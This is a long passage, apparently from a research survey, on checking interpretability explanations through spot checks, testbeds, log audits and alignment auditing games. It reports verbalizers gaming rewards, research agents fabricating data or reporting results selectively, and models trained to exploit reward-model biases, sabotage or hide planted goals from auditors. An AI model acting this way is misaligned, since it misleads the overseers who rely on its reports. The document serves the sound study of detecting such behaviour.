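A reconstruction score, like a judge's approval, is weak evidence that an explanation is true if false explanations pass almost as easily as true ones. If researchers trusted any NLA with an FVE above 0.65, they would accept both of Zhang and Turner's versions, including the one whose claims were almost all implausible.

Training is largely responsible for this. A high FVE would be impressive if someone had written the descriptions without knowing how they would be scored. But an NLA's two models adjust to each other over many rounds, and training keeps whatever raises the score, true or not. Researchers test the models on new activations, which shows that they haven't just memorised the old ones, but doesn't rule out that they have learned a general way of communicating through false statements.

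The same can happen with a score meant to measure faithfulness more directly. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a claim under the reward.

Researchers can get better evidence from a test that wasn't used in training, such as an independent reconstructor or questions the verbalizer wasn't trained to help answer. They also have to keep the test out of later training. For example, a verbalizer rewarded for names that appear in the text can score well by copying more names, and the share of correct names is then no longer a good measure of whether its other claims are true.

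## Human spot checks and what a sample can show

People can't check a million explanations, but they can check a few hundred chosen at random and estimate how many of the rest are right. Factories do something similar when an inspector tests a sample of light bulbs from each batch and accepts the whole batch if few enough are faulty. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling. Applied to explanations, it stops the regress of AIs checking other AIs at human judgement, so it works only as well as people can tell right explanations from wrong ones.

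### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share *e* of the explanations are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is about −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

If all *n* explanations in a sample are right, people can say with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such samples would contain at least one error.

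If 300 explanations are checked and none is wrong, up to 1% of the full set may still be wrong, which is 10,000 in a million. This limit is the same for 16,000 explanations as for 16 million. Lowering it to 0.01% requires checking 30,000 explanations and finding none wrong, which takes two and a half working years at ten minutes each. Errors in the sample raise the limit to about 4.7/*n* for one error and 6.3/*n* for two, where *n* is the number of explanations checked.

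Real samples are often much smaller. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents keep a meta-analysis up to date. An auditing agent found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but even if it missed nothing in those 30, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain such an error. The researchers also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Of the 50 explanations that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, 38% failed. If those 50 can be treated as a random sample, the true failure rate could be between about 26% and 52%.

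### When 20 explanations matter most

An average error rate treats every explanation as equally important. Suppose 20 of the million explanations concern dangerous behaviour. If only those 20 are wrong, the error rate is just 0.002%.

If people check a random share *f* of the explanations, each of the 20 has a chance of 1 − *f* of escaping. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

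1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰

For a sample of 300, *f* is 0.0003 and the chance of including at least one of the 20 is about 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% requires *f* to be about 0.139, or 139,000 checks, which would take one person more than 11 working years. Even then, the sample might include only one or two of them. A 95% chance of including all 20 would take about 997,000 checks.

It makes more sense to check important explanations more often. Suppose people can list 2,000 explanations that might concern dangerous behaviour, and the list includes all 20 that the check is meant to find. A random sample of 300 from this list has a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20, and one person could check the entire list in about two months.

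Anyone who also wants the overall error rate has to correct for the uneven sampling. Let *N* be the total number of explanations, *q*ᵢ the chance that a given draw picks explanation *i*, and *x*ᵢ 1 if that explanation is wrong and 0 if it is right. The corrected estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ / (*N* *q*ᵢ)

An explanation that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. For example, suppose people check 150 explanations from the list and 150 from the other 998,000. They find 15 errors in the first group and three in the second. The raw error rate is 18 out of 300, or 6%, but the corrected estimate is about 2%.

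Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this kind of correction to choose which images to show people. They wanted to measure how well an explanation matches a neuron's activations across a whole image collection, but most images don't contain the relevant concept. So they favoured images on which the neuron fired strongly and in which another model, SigLIP, detected the concept. This was about as accurate as uniform sampling with 30 times as many images. They also gave every image at least a small chance of selection, so that SigLIP's mistakes couldn't rule any image out.

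Someone still has to decide which explanations are high-stakes. The easiest way is to search the explainer's labels for words like "weapon" or "deception", but this relies on the same labels that are being checked. If the explainer wrongly described five of the 20 neurons as responding to commas, the search would miss them. People would check the other 15, perhaps find all their labels correct, and conclude that the explainer is reliable about dangerous behaviour, when it was wrong in a quarter of the cases. Checking more of the list wouldn't help, because the wrong labels keep those five off it. 150 random checks outside the list would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding any of them.

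Building the list from measurements would be better. A program can run the subject model on harmful requests and jailbreaks, then list the neurons that fire unusually strongly or whose ablation changes the answer, whatever their labels. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling based only on measured activations also beat uniform sampling, though by less than when they used SigLIP. But the list would still depend on the texts. In Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032, the neurons that detect the year might not activate on any of them. People should also draw the sample only after the explainer has finished, so that its behaviour can't depend on which explanations they will check.

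### How good the human check is

The 3/*n* limit holds only if people recognise every wrong explanation they see. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, cites a study in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. If people recognised a third of wrong explanations and found none in a sample of 300, there could still be up to 30,000 wrong explanations in a million.

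Studies of interpretability usually report whether raters agree. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 SAE features without seeing each other's ratings or the automatic scores. The explanations covered what makes a feature fire, what it adds to the output, and how the two are connected. When the researchers rated how plausible the connection was, their ratings correlated at 0.865 with each other, and at 0.809 and 0.777 with the automatic score. They agreed less on whether a feature's input and output were the same concept, different but related concepts, or unrelated, giving the same answer 70% of the time.

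*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports similar agreement on a test without labels, in which people or models try to spot the text that doesn't belong with a feature's other examples. Two people's scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87, while human and model scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.84, with the smallest model lowest. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the work of the explainer and the judge on 30 features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. People and models can therefore agree on most individual predictions but still differ more in how they would rank the features.

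Raters can also agree and be wrong. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), people compared new texts with examples that activated a feature. A language model had written 62 of the new texts to fit the feature, but they failed to activate it. Raters still called 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Someone who approves a label because it fits the examples could easily make the same mistake, so a good spot check includes running the subject model on new texts.

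Cheaper raters make more mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues paid crowd workers to say whether images contained clear concepts such as lizards, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If 1% of images contain a lizard, one worker's "yes" raises the probability that an image contains one to only about 6%, and three independent yeses raise it to about 75%. The final study used two workers per image and cost $0.72 per explanation, or $216 for 300.

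The five explanation methods ranked in roughly the same order on human and automatic scores. However, SigLIP produced the automatic scores, and the researchers also used its guesses to interpret the workers' answers for the main human scores. When they left its guesses out, only the second and third methods swapped places, and only for one of the two image models.

People also have to decide what counts as wrong. Only two of Parkhamchuk and Payne's 19 bad explanations were factually false, so the error rate was 4% or 38% depending on the standard. Even a true label may not say much. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that 82.1% of the features in one set shared their human-written label with at least one other feature, and 40.3% shared it with at least nine. (Experts sometimes dispute each other's labels as well.)

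Careful human work can also score badly on automatic tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features using prompts and steering. Their explanations averaged 58% on detection, compared with 81% for the agent and 85% for one-shot labels. For one feature, the explanation "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human explanations were better but harder for a judge to apply. That is plausible, but they also set the criteria the human explanations were written to meet.

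### A convincing label that changed with the texts

People can misinterpret a neuron even when they look at its real activations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it questions from the website Quora and looked at the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. These were questions about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash, so "song titles" seemed a good label.

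On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top examples were about historical events and began with dates. On sentences from novels, its top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have found the matching label convincing.

The researchers then had two people look for patterns in the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

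Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT represents sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the top examples in any one collection tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers a different region of the model's possible activations, so what the top examples have in common changes from one collection to the next.

BERT is far older than the models researchers now study, and the experiment looked only at the strongest activations. But the lesson still applies to sampling, and testingthewaters raised a similar concern about Goodfire's neuron results in November 2026. If people check 300 labels against the texts the explainer used, they can find every label right and still learn little about how well the labels fit other texts. They need to check a random sample of explanations against new texts.

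### Checking the conclusion or the log

People can check a research agent's experiment log as well as its conclusion. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes agents that made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment, presented poor results as meaningful, and mistook bugs for breakthroughs. A final report may show none of these problems. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer that read only the paper could not tell if an agent had fabricated every ablation in it.

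Sometimes each reported result is defensible, and the problem is how the agent chose it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data but opposite beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The two groups tended to reach opposing conclusions, even when the researchers had removed any real relationship from the data. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

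Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then read summaries of 40 of the analyses on real data, with three reviewers for each. In 78% of them, a majority of the three found no major error, though reviewers often disagreed. They may well have been right about each analysis, but they couldn't see the other 99 models from the summaries, because those appeared only in the log. An interpretability agent would create the same problem if it tried many prompts and reported only those that fit its theory.

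*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs and code help an AI auditor. A language model looked for four kinds of flaw, including selective reporting, in AI-generated research projects, half of which were flawed. When it saw only each project's paper, it flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a flaw. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of a flaw by 2.6.

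People can also find more errors when they have logs and an AI auditor that can search them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the logs and the auditor, and found an average of 3.5 each, still missing about 90%. The groups were small and none had the logs without the auditor, so we can't tell how much the logs and the auditor each contributed.

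Logs also take a long time to read. Parkhamchuk and Payne's long runs contained 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. At about 250 words per minute, reading the log of one run would take roughly 3 to 17 hours. The table compares this with ten-minute checks of the conclusions.

| What people do | Time for 300 explanations | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the conclusion on new texts | 50 hours | Labels that are false or too broad on those texts | Selective reporting and invented experiments |
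| Read the full log | About 900 to 5,000 hours | Experiments that the agent invented, misreported or left out | Mistakes that the agent's own experiments couldn't reveal |

Testing a simple label on new texts is usually a better use of time than reading the log, because an invented experiment matters less if the label's predictions are correct. The log matters more for claims about why a model gave an answer, because those claims take much longer to test from scratch. People could test all 300 conclusions and read the logs for a random 20.

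Reading a log doesn't replace scientific judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human expert criticised an agent for making "a huge leap" from limited experiments to a general claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 72 student projects in which AI reviewers reliably caught technical problems but missed interpretive ones, so human and AI reviewers may complement each other.

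An AI auditor can search logs much faster than people can, but its judgments also need checking. People can at least check the errors it reports. In one session of the study by Queen and colleagues, a participant pointed to evidence in a figure and the auditor withdrew its objection. Errors that the auditor overlooks are harder to find. To estimate how many it misses, researchers can plant errors themselves and count how many it catches. When Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims in a report, an auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the logs and 0.268 with the report alone, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The test measures only whether a report matches its log, so an auditor could get a perfect score even if the project's experiments were badly designed.

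## Test networks whose workings are known

To test an explainer, researchers can build a *testbed*, which is a network, or a function that behaves like part of one, whose correct explanation they already know. They can then count the explainer's mistakes, which is rarely possible with an ordinary network. They often still need a judge to decide whether the explainer's description means the same thing as the correct one, but this is much easier than deciding whether an explanation is true of a network that nobody understands.

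### Functions written by hand

The simplest testbeds use functions instead of networks. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) generated more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of trained networks and had language models explain them. About 1,000 work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. A string function might reverse a word and then replace one letter with another. For the rest, an open language model called Vicuna follows a hidden instruction, such as returning high values for words about plants. Some functions have exceptions. One gives a country's capital but returns 0 for countries in Asia.

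The explainer chooses inputs and sees the outputs, but it can't look inside the function. For a numeric function *f*, it writes a program *g* that should do the same thing. Its error is

average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / average of *f*(*x*)²

for *x* between −128 and 128, and an error below 0.1 counts as a success. For descriptions in words, a judge reads the description and three examples, only one of which comes from the real function, and picks the one that fits. It does this ten times per function.

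GPT-4, the best explainer in the study, wrote successful programs for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions in words did better, scoring 82% for strings, 78% for factual relations and 56% for topics such as plants, where guessing would score 33%. Overall, it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Giving it a few relevant words to start with raised its score for topics to 89%. Without them, it tended to try words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids.

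GPT-4 is long out of date, so its mistakes are now more interesting than its scores. Schwettmann and colleagues found that it usually got the general behaviour right but missed local details. For example, one function responded to road transport. GPT-4 described it as responding to "ground transportation vehicles", even though it had tried "train" and got a value of only 0.13, compared with 0.98 for "bus".

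Another function stays close to 9.7 until about *x* = 4, then falls to about 0.7 by *x* = 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got the correct outputs, including 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. It then reported that the fall happens between −6 and 0, which contradicted its own results.

GPT-4's program for this function would still pass. Its error is about 0.04, because the score averages over the whole range and the program is badly wrong on only a small part of it. A description that leaves out a function's exception can also get eight of the ten questions right, because only two are about the exception. An explainer can therefore do well on a testbed while missing the kind of rare exception that safety researchers worry about, even though the testbed's makers deliberately included it.

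### From a program to a network

Functions test whether an explainer can plan experiments and draw conclusions, but explaining a network also means working out which internal parts do what. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the network carries out the program, the program is the correct explanation.

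One of their examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

The compiler turns line 1 into an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. It turns lines 2 and 3 into an *attention head*, which moves information between tokens. The residual stream holds 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one stores the mark from line 1, and one stores the fraction from line 3.

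When the head computes its output at position *i*, it gives every position *j* a score *s*ᵢⱼ and then a weight

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

The compiler sets the score to about 100 for the positions that line 2 selects and much lower for all others. At the third token, line 2 selects three positions, so each gets a weight of e¹⁰⁰ / 3e¹⁰⁰, or 1/3, and the others get practically nothing. The head multiplies each mark by its weight and adds up the results. For the input "x a c x", the network computes:

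| Token | Mark from the MLP layer | Marks that the head averages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

In a correct explanation, the MLP layer detects "x" and the head computes the running fraction of "x" tokens. An explainer that wrote that the head counts them would be wrong, because at the third token the count is 1 but the output is 1/3.

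Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so an explainer can find it by looking. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more natural by training them to work with fewer numbers per token. The "x" network still worked with six instead of 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's. It encoded where each number should go differently, so the program was no longer an exact explanation of it.

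The networks in *InterpBench* (2024) are more like naturally trained networks than compiled ones are, but their circuits are still known. The researchers train a small transformer to follow the circuit of a compiled network. During training, they swap activations between inputs and adjust the transformer until each swap changes the output as it would in the compiled network. They also penalise contributions from parts outside the circuit. The collection has 85 networks based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of a well-known circuit in GPT-2.

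### Agents as circuit explainers

Benchmarks of this kind have mostly tested whether a method can find a circuit, as the 2025 benchmark MIB does. Once a circuit is found, someone still has to explain what its parts do. In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested research agents on this step in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They took 84 InterpBench networks and used the original programs to write a correct description of each of the 163 parts in the networks' circuits.

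Their agent, HyVE, starts with a list of the parts in a circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It studies one part at a time:

1. It plans some observations, writes code to make them, and summarises the results.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It designs an intervention that should support or refute the hypothesis, and writes and runs the code.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another, up to a limit of three.

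At the end, HyVE gives each part one of five role labels, describes in a sentence what the part does, and states what task the whole network performs.

In the "x" network, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the MLP layer's output for "x" differed from its output for other tokens by about 2.65, while the outputs for other tokens differed from each other by at most 0.07. It hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, HyVE replaced the layer's output for an "x" with its output for a "c". This moved the network's answer about 97% of the way to its answer for a real "c", and the reverse swap moved it 99% of the way in the other direction. HyVE's final explanation was almost identical to the correct one.

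Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower of the two grades. On a sample of ten networks, these grades agreed well with human raters' grades. The human raters also scored how well each planned experiment would test its hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Correct role labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors | Quality of planned tests (0 to 2) |
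|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role labels are easier to guess than they might seem, because 72 of the 120 MLP layers are labeled "mapper" and 32 of the 43 attention heads are labeled "aggregator". An agent that called every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 parts right, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen got 67%, only three points higher. The descriptions are harder to guess, and no model scored above 0.6 on them.

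Most failures happened when the agents tested their hypotheses, rather than when they came up with them. Human raters scored whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, and the three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41, often because it added details it had no evidence for. A hypothesis that follows from the observations can still be wrong, so the agent has to test it.

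Some tests couldn't have distinguished a right hypothesis from a wrong one. In a network that detects spam keywords, an agent hypothesised that an MLP layer combined information from earlier words. It planned to swap the layer's activations at the spam words, switch off one neuron, and see whether the network did worse. Almost any useful layer would pass such a test, whether or not it used earlier words. Other tests were well designed but never produced a result. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of basic programming mistakes such as arrays with the wrong dimensions.

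Agents could also get the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on only 15 of the networks, and in four cases it worked out the task from the examples alone, without loading the network.

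An untested guess gets full marks on a testbed if it turns out to be right, but on an ordinary network readers have no known answer to compare it with, so they depend on the tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that people should not accept a plausible explanation without a successful intervention, and that human reviewers should still be able to see failed or incomplete experiments.

### Language models with a hidden behaviour

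Other testbeds use full-sized language models. Researchers train a model to have an unwanted behaviour or goal, and an auditor who hasn't seen the training has to discover it. The researchers know what they trained the model to do, although nobody knows what each of its neurons does.

The best-known example, from 2025, is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high scores from *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win the game, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, beyond noticing individual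 behaviors such as adding chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden goal. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If attempts were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success, so probably either the combined system lost some correct findings or the agents tended to fail in the same way.

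Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. By Anthropic's figures, auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA's verbalizer on the model's activations. Some of the resulting descriptions called the behaviour an example of known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected this behaviour to the others.

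This is some of the best evidence that verbalizers can produce true statements about a model that an auditor wouldn't otherwise have found. But the auditors failed at least 85% of the time, even though they had help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

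The auditors also did not always need an NLA. When they could search the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. There might be no document that explains a behaviour nobody planted.

Sheshadri and colleagues studied a wider range of hidden behaviours, 14 in all, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

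With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many unfinished texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%. Tools that look inside the model helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training.

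Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The agent could also have the right evidence and miss its significance. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Some tools misled the agent. When it steered models to be more honest, they often confessed to bad behaviour they didn't have, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

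These success rates also don't measure how reliable an auditor's claims are. The agent gives ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them is right, so a successful report may contain nine false statements. The agent also knows that each model has a planted behaviour. To measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm, researchers have to include models without a planted behaviour.

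Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did include such models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than the models in AuditBench, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

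### Whether the results carry over

Test networks built to have known workings differ in several ways from the networks whose explanations people want to trust. The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have fewer than two parts on average, while a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which works out who a sentence refers to, has 26 attention heads. Each test network also does only one well-defined task, using a short program. Lindner and colleagues note that Tracr can't express a part that makes some next tokens a little more likely, which is what many parts of real language models do.

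Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained network. They chose a circuit with ten parts that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and worked out the correct roles themselves through experiments. Human raters then graded the agents' descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

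Gemini had the best descriptions on the built networks and by far the worst on this circuit. Some parts of this circuit contain information about the answer but have little effect on it, and Gemini often treated them as causes. The built networks offered few chances to make this mistake, because their makers had penalised contributions from outside the circuit and the agents only had to explain parts inside it. Claude and GPT-5.4 did well, so skill on testbeds can carry over. But the order of the models changed completely, so people couldn't have used the benchmark to pick the best explainer for this circuit. The exact scores are uncertain, since they come from only ten parts in a single circuit. The circuit was also much larger than most of the built ones, which may have caused some of the difficulty.

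Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They cite evidence that narrow extra training changes only a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that emerges gradually from a large and varied training set could be spread much more widely. They don't test such a behaviour, but their results show how much a behaviour's origin can matter. Across all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training.

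The makers of these testbeds mostly agree with the criticism. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a "minimum bar", and Anthropic describes its auditing game as a toy model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resemble future ones. Failures on testbeds are therefore more useful than successes. An agent that can't explain a two-part circuit probably can't explain a 26-part one. There could be exceptions, because some methods might rely on properties that only natural networks have, as Lindner and colleagues point out.

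Researchers can occasionally check an explanation of a behaviour that arose naturally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer kept describing the user as a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is better evidence about natural networks than another auditing game would be. But it is one case that the researchers chose to present, and it doesn't show how often such leads turn out to be wrong.

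To measure that, researchers would need many natural networks with known answers. They could use circuits already explained in published papers, but an agent may have read those papers. Khan and colleagues left the GPT-2 circuit out of their benchmark for this reason.

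## Comparing research agents with published human analyses

Researchers have worked out a few circuits in natural networks by hand and published what each part does. To test a research agent, evaluators can give it the same network and parts and check whether it reaches the published conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but they concluded that such scores can be systematically misleading.

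### Who gets the drink

The best-known of these circuits performs *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

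An attention head "attends to" the tokens that it gives high weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and three main kinds share the work:

1. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on a signal that this name has already appeared.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They use that signal to steer later heads away from "John".
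3. *Name mover heads* also act at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the head's five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on 18 of the circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the eight backups that take over when the name movers are ablated.

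### The agent and its score

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one part of a circuit at a time. It had four tools:

- one that lists the tokens in a prompt with their positions;
- one that shows which tokens a head attends to;
- the *logit lens*, which translates a part's output directly into probabilities for the next token;
- *patching*, which swaps activations between prompts, as in the experiments above.

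After each round of results, the agent proposed two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. Its instructions required it to use patching before reaching a conclusion.

In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), a name mover. In a sentence where Gregory gives something to Joseph, the head gave "Joseph" a weight of 0.81. The agent then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names and added a third person to the sentence. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name. This is recognisably a description of a name mover, but it attributes to one head what several heads do together. On Wang and colleagues' account, head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from the giver. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which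 none of its experiments could have shown.

Haklay and colleagues used six published analyses:

| Task | Subject model | Parts | Groups of parts with one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Choosing a later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17…") | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Recalling the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
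| Tracking which box holds which object | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

Once the agent had explained every part, Claude sorted the parts into groups with a shared function. A judge, GPT-5, then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. This gave three scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of parts whose explanation the judge matched to the right description.
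- *Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same for the agent's groups. If the judge matches a group to "name mover heads", and the paper lists three of its four heads as name movers, the group scores 75%. The final score is the average over groups.
- *Component assignment accuracy* needs no judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the paper's groups so that they overlap as much as possible, then counts the share of parts that end up in the right group.

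The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a part. It scored fairly high, though it usually didn't match the experts perfectly. But a one-shot baseline did about as well. For the baseline, Haklay and colleagues ran the tools on ten prompts, gave Claude all the results at once, and asked it for an explanation with no further experiments.

The scoring may partly explain the tie. The judge has to choose one of the published descriptions, so an explanation only needs to be closer to the right one than to the others. The task about years has two descriptions, so a judge picking at random would be right half the time. Careful experiments can improve an explanation a lot without changing which description is closest to it.

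### Errors in the answer key

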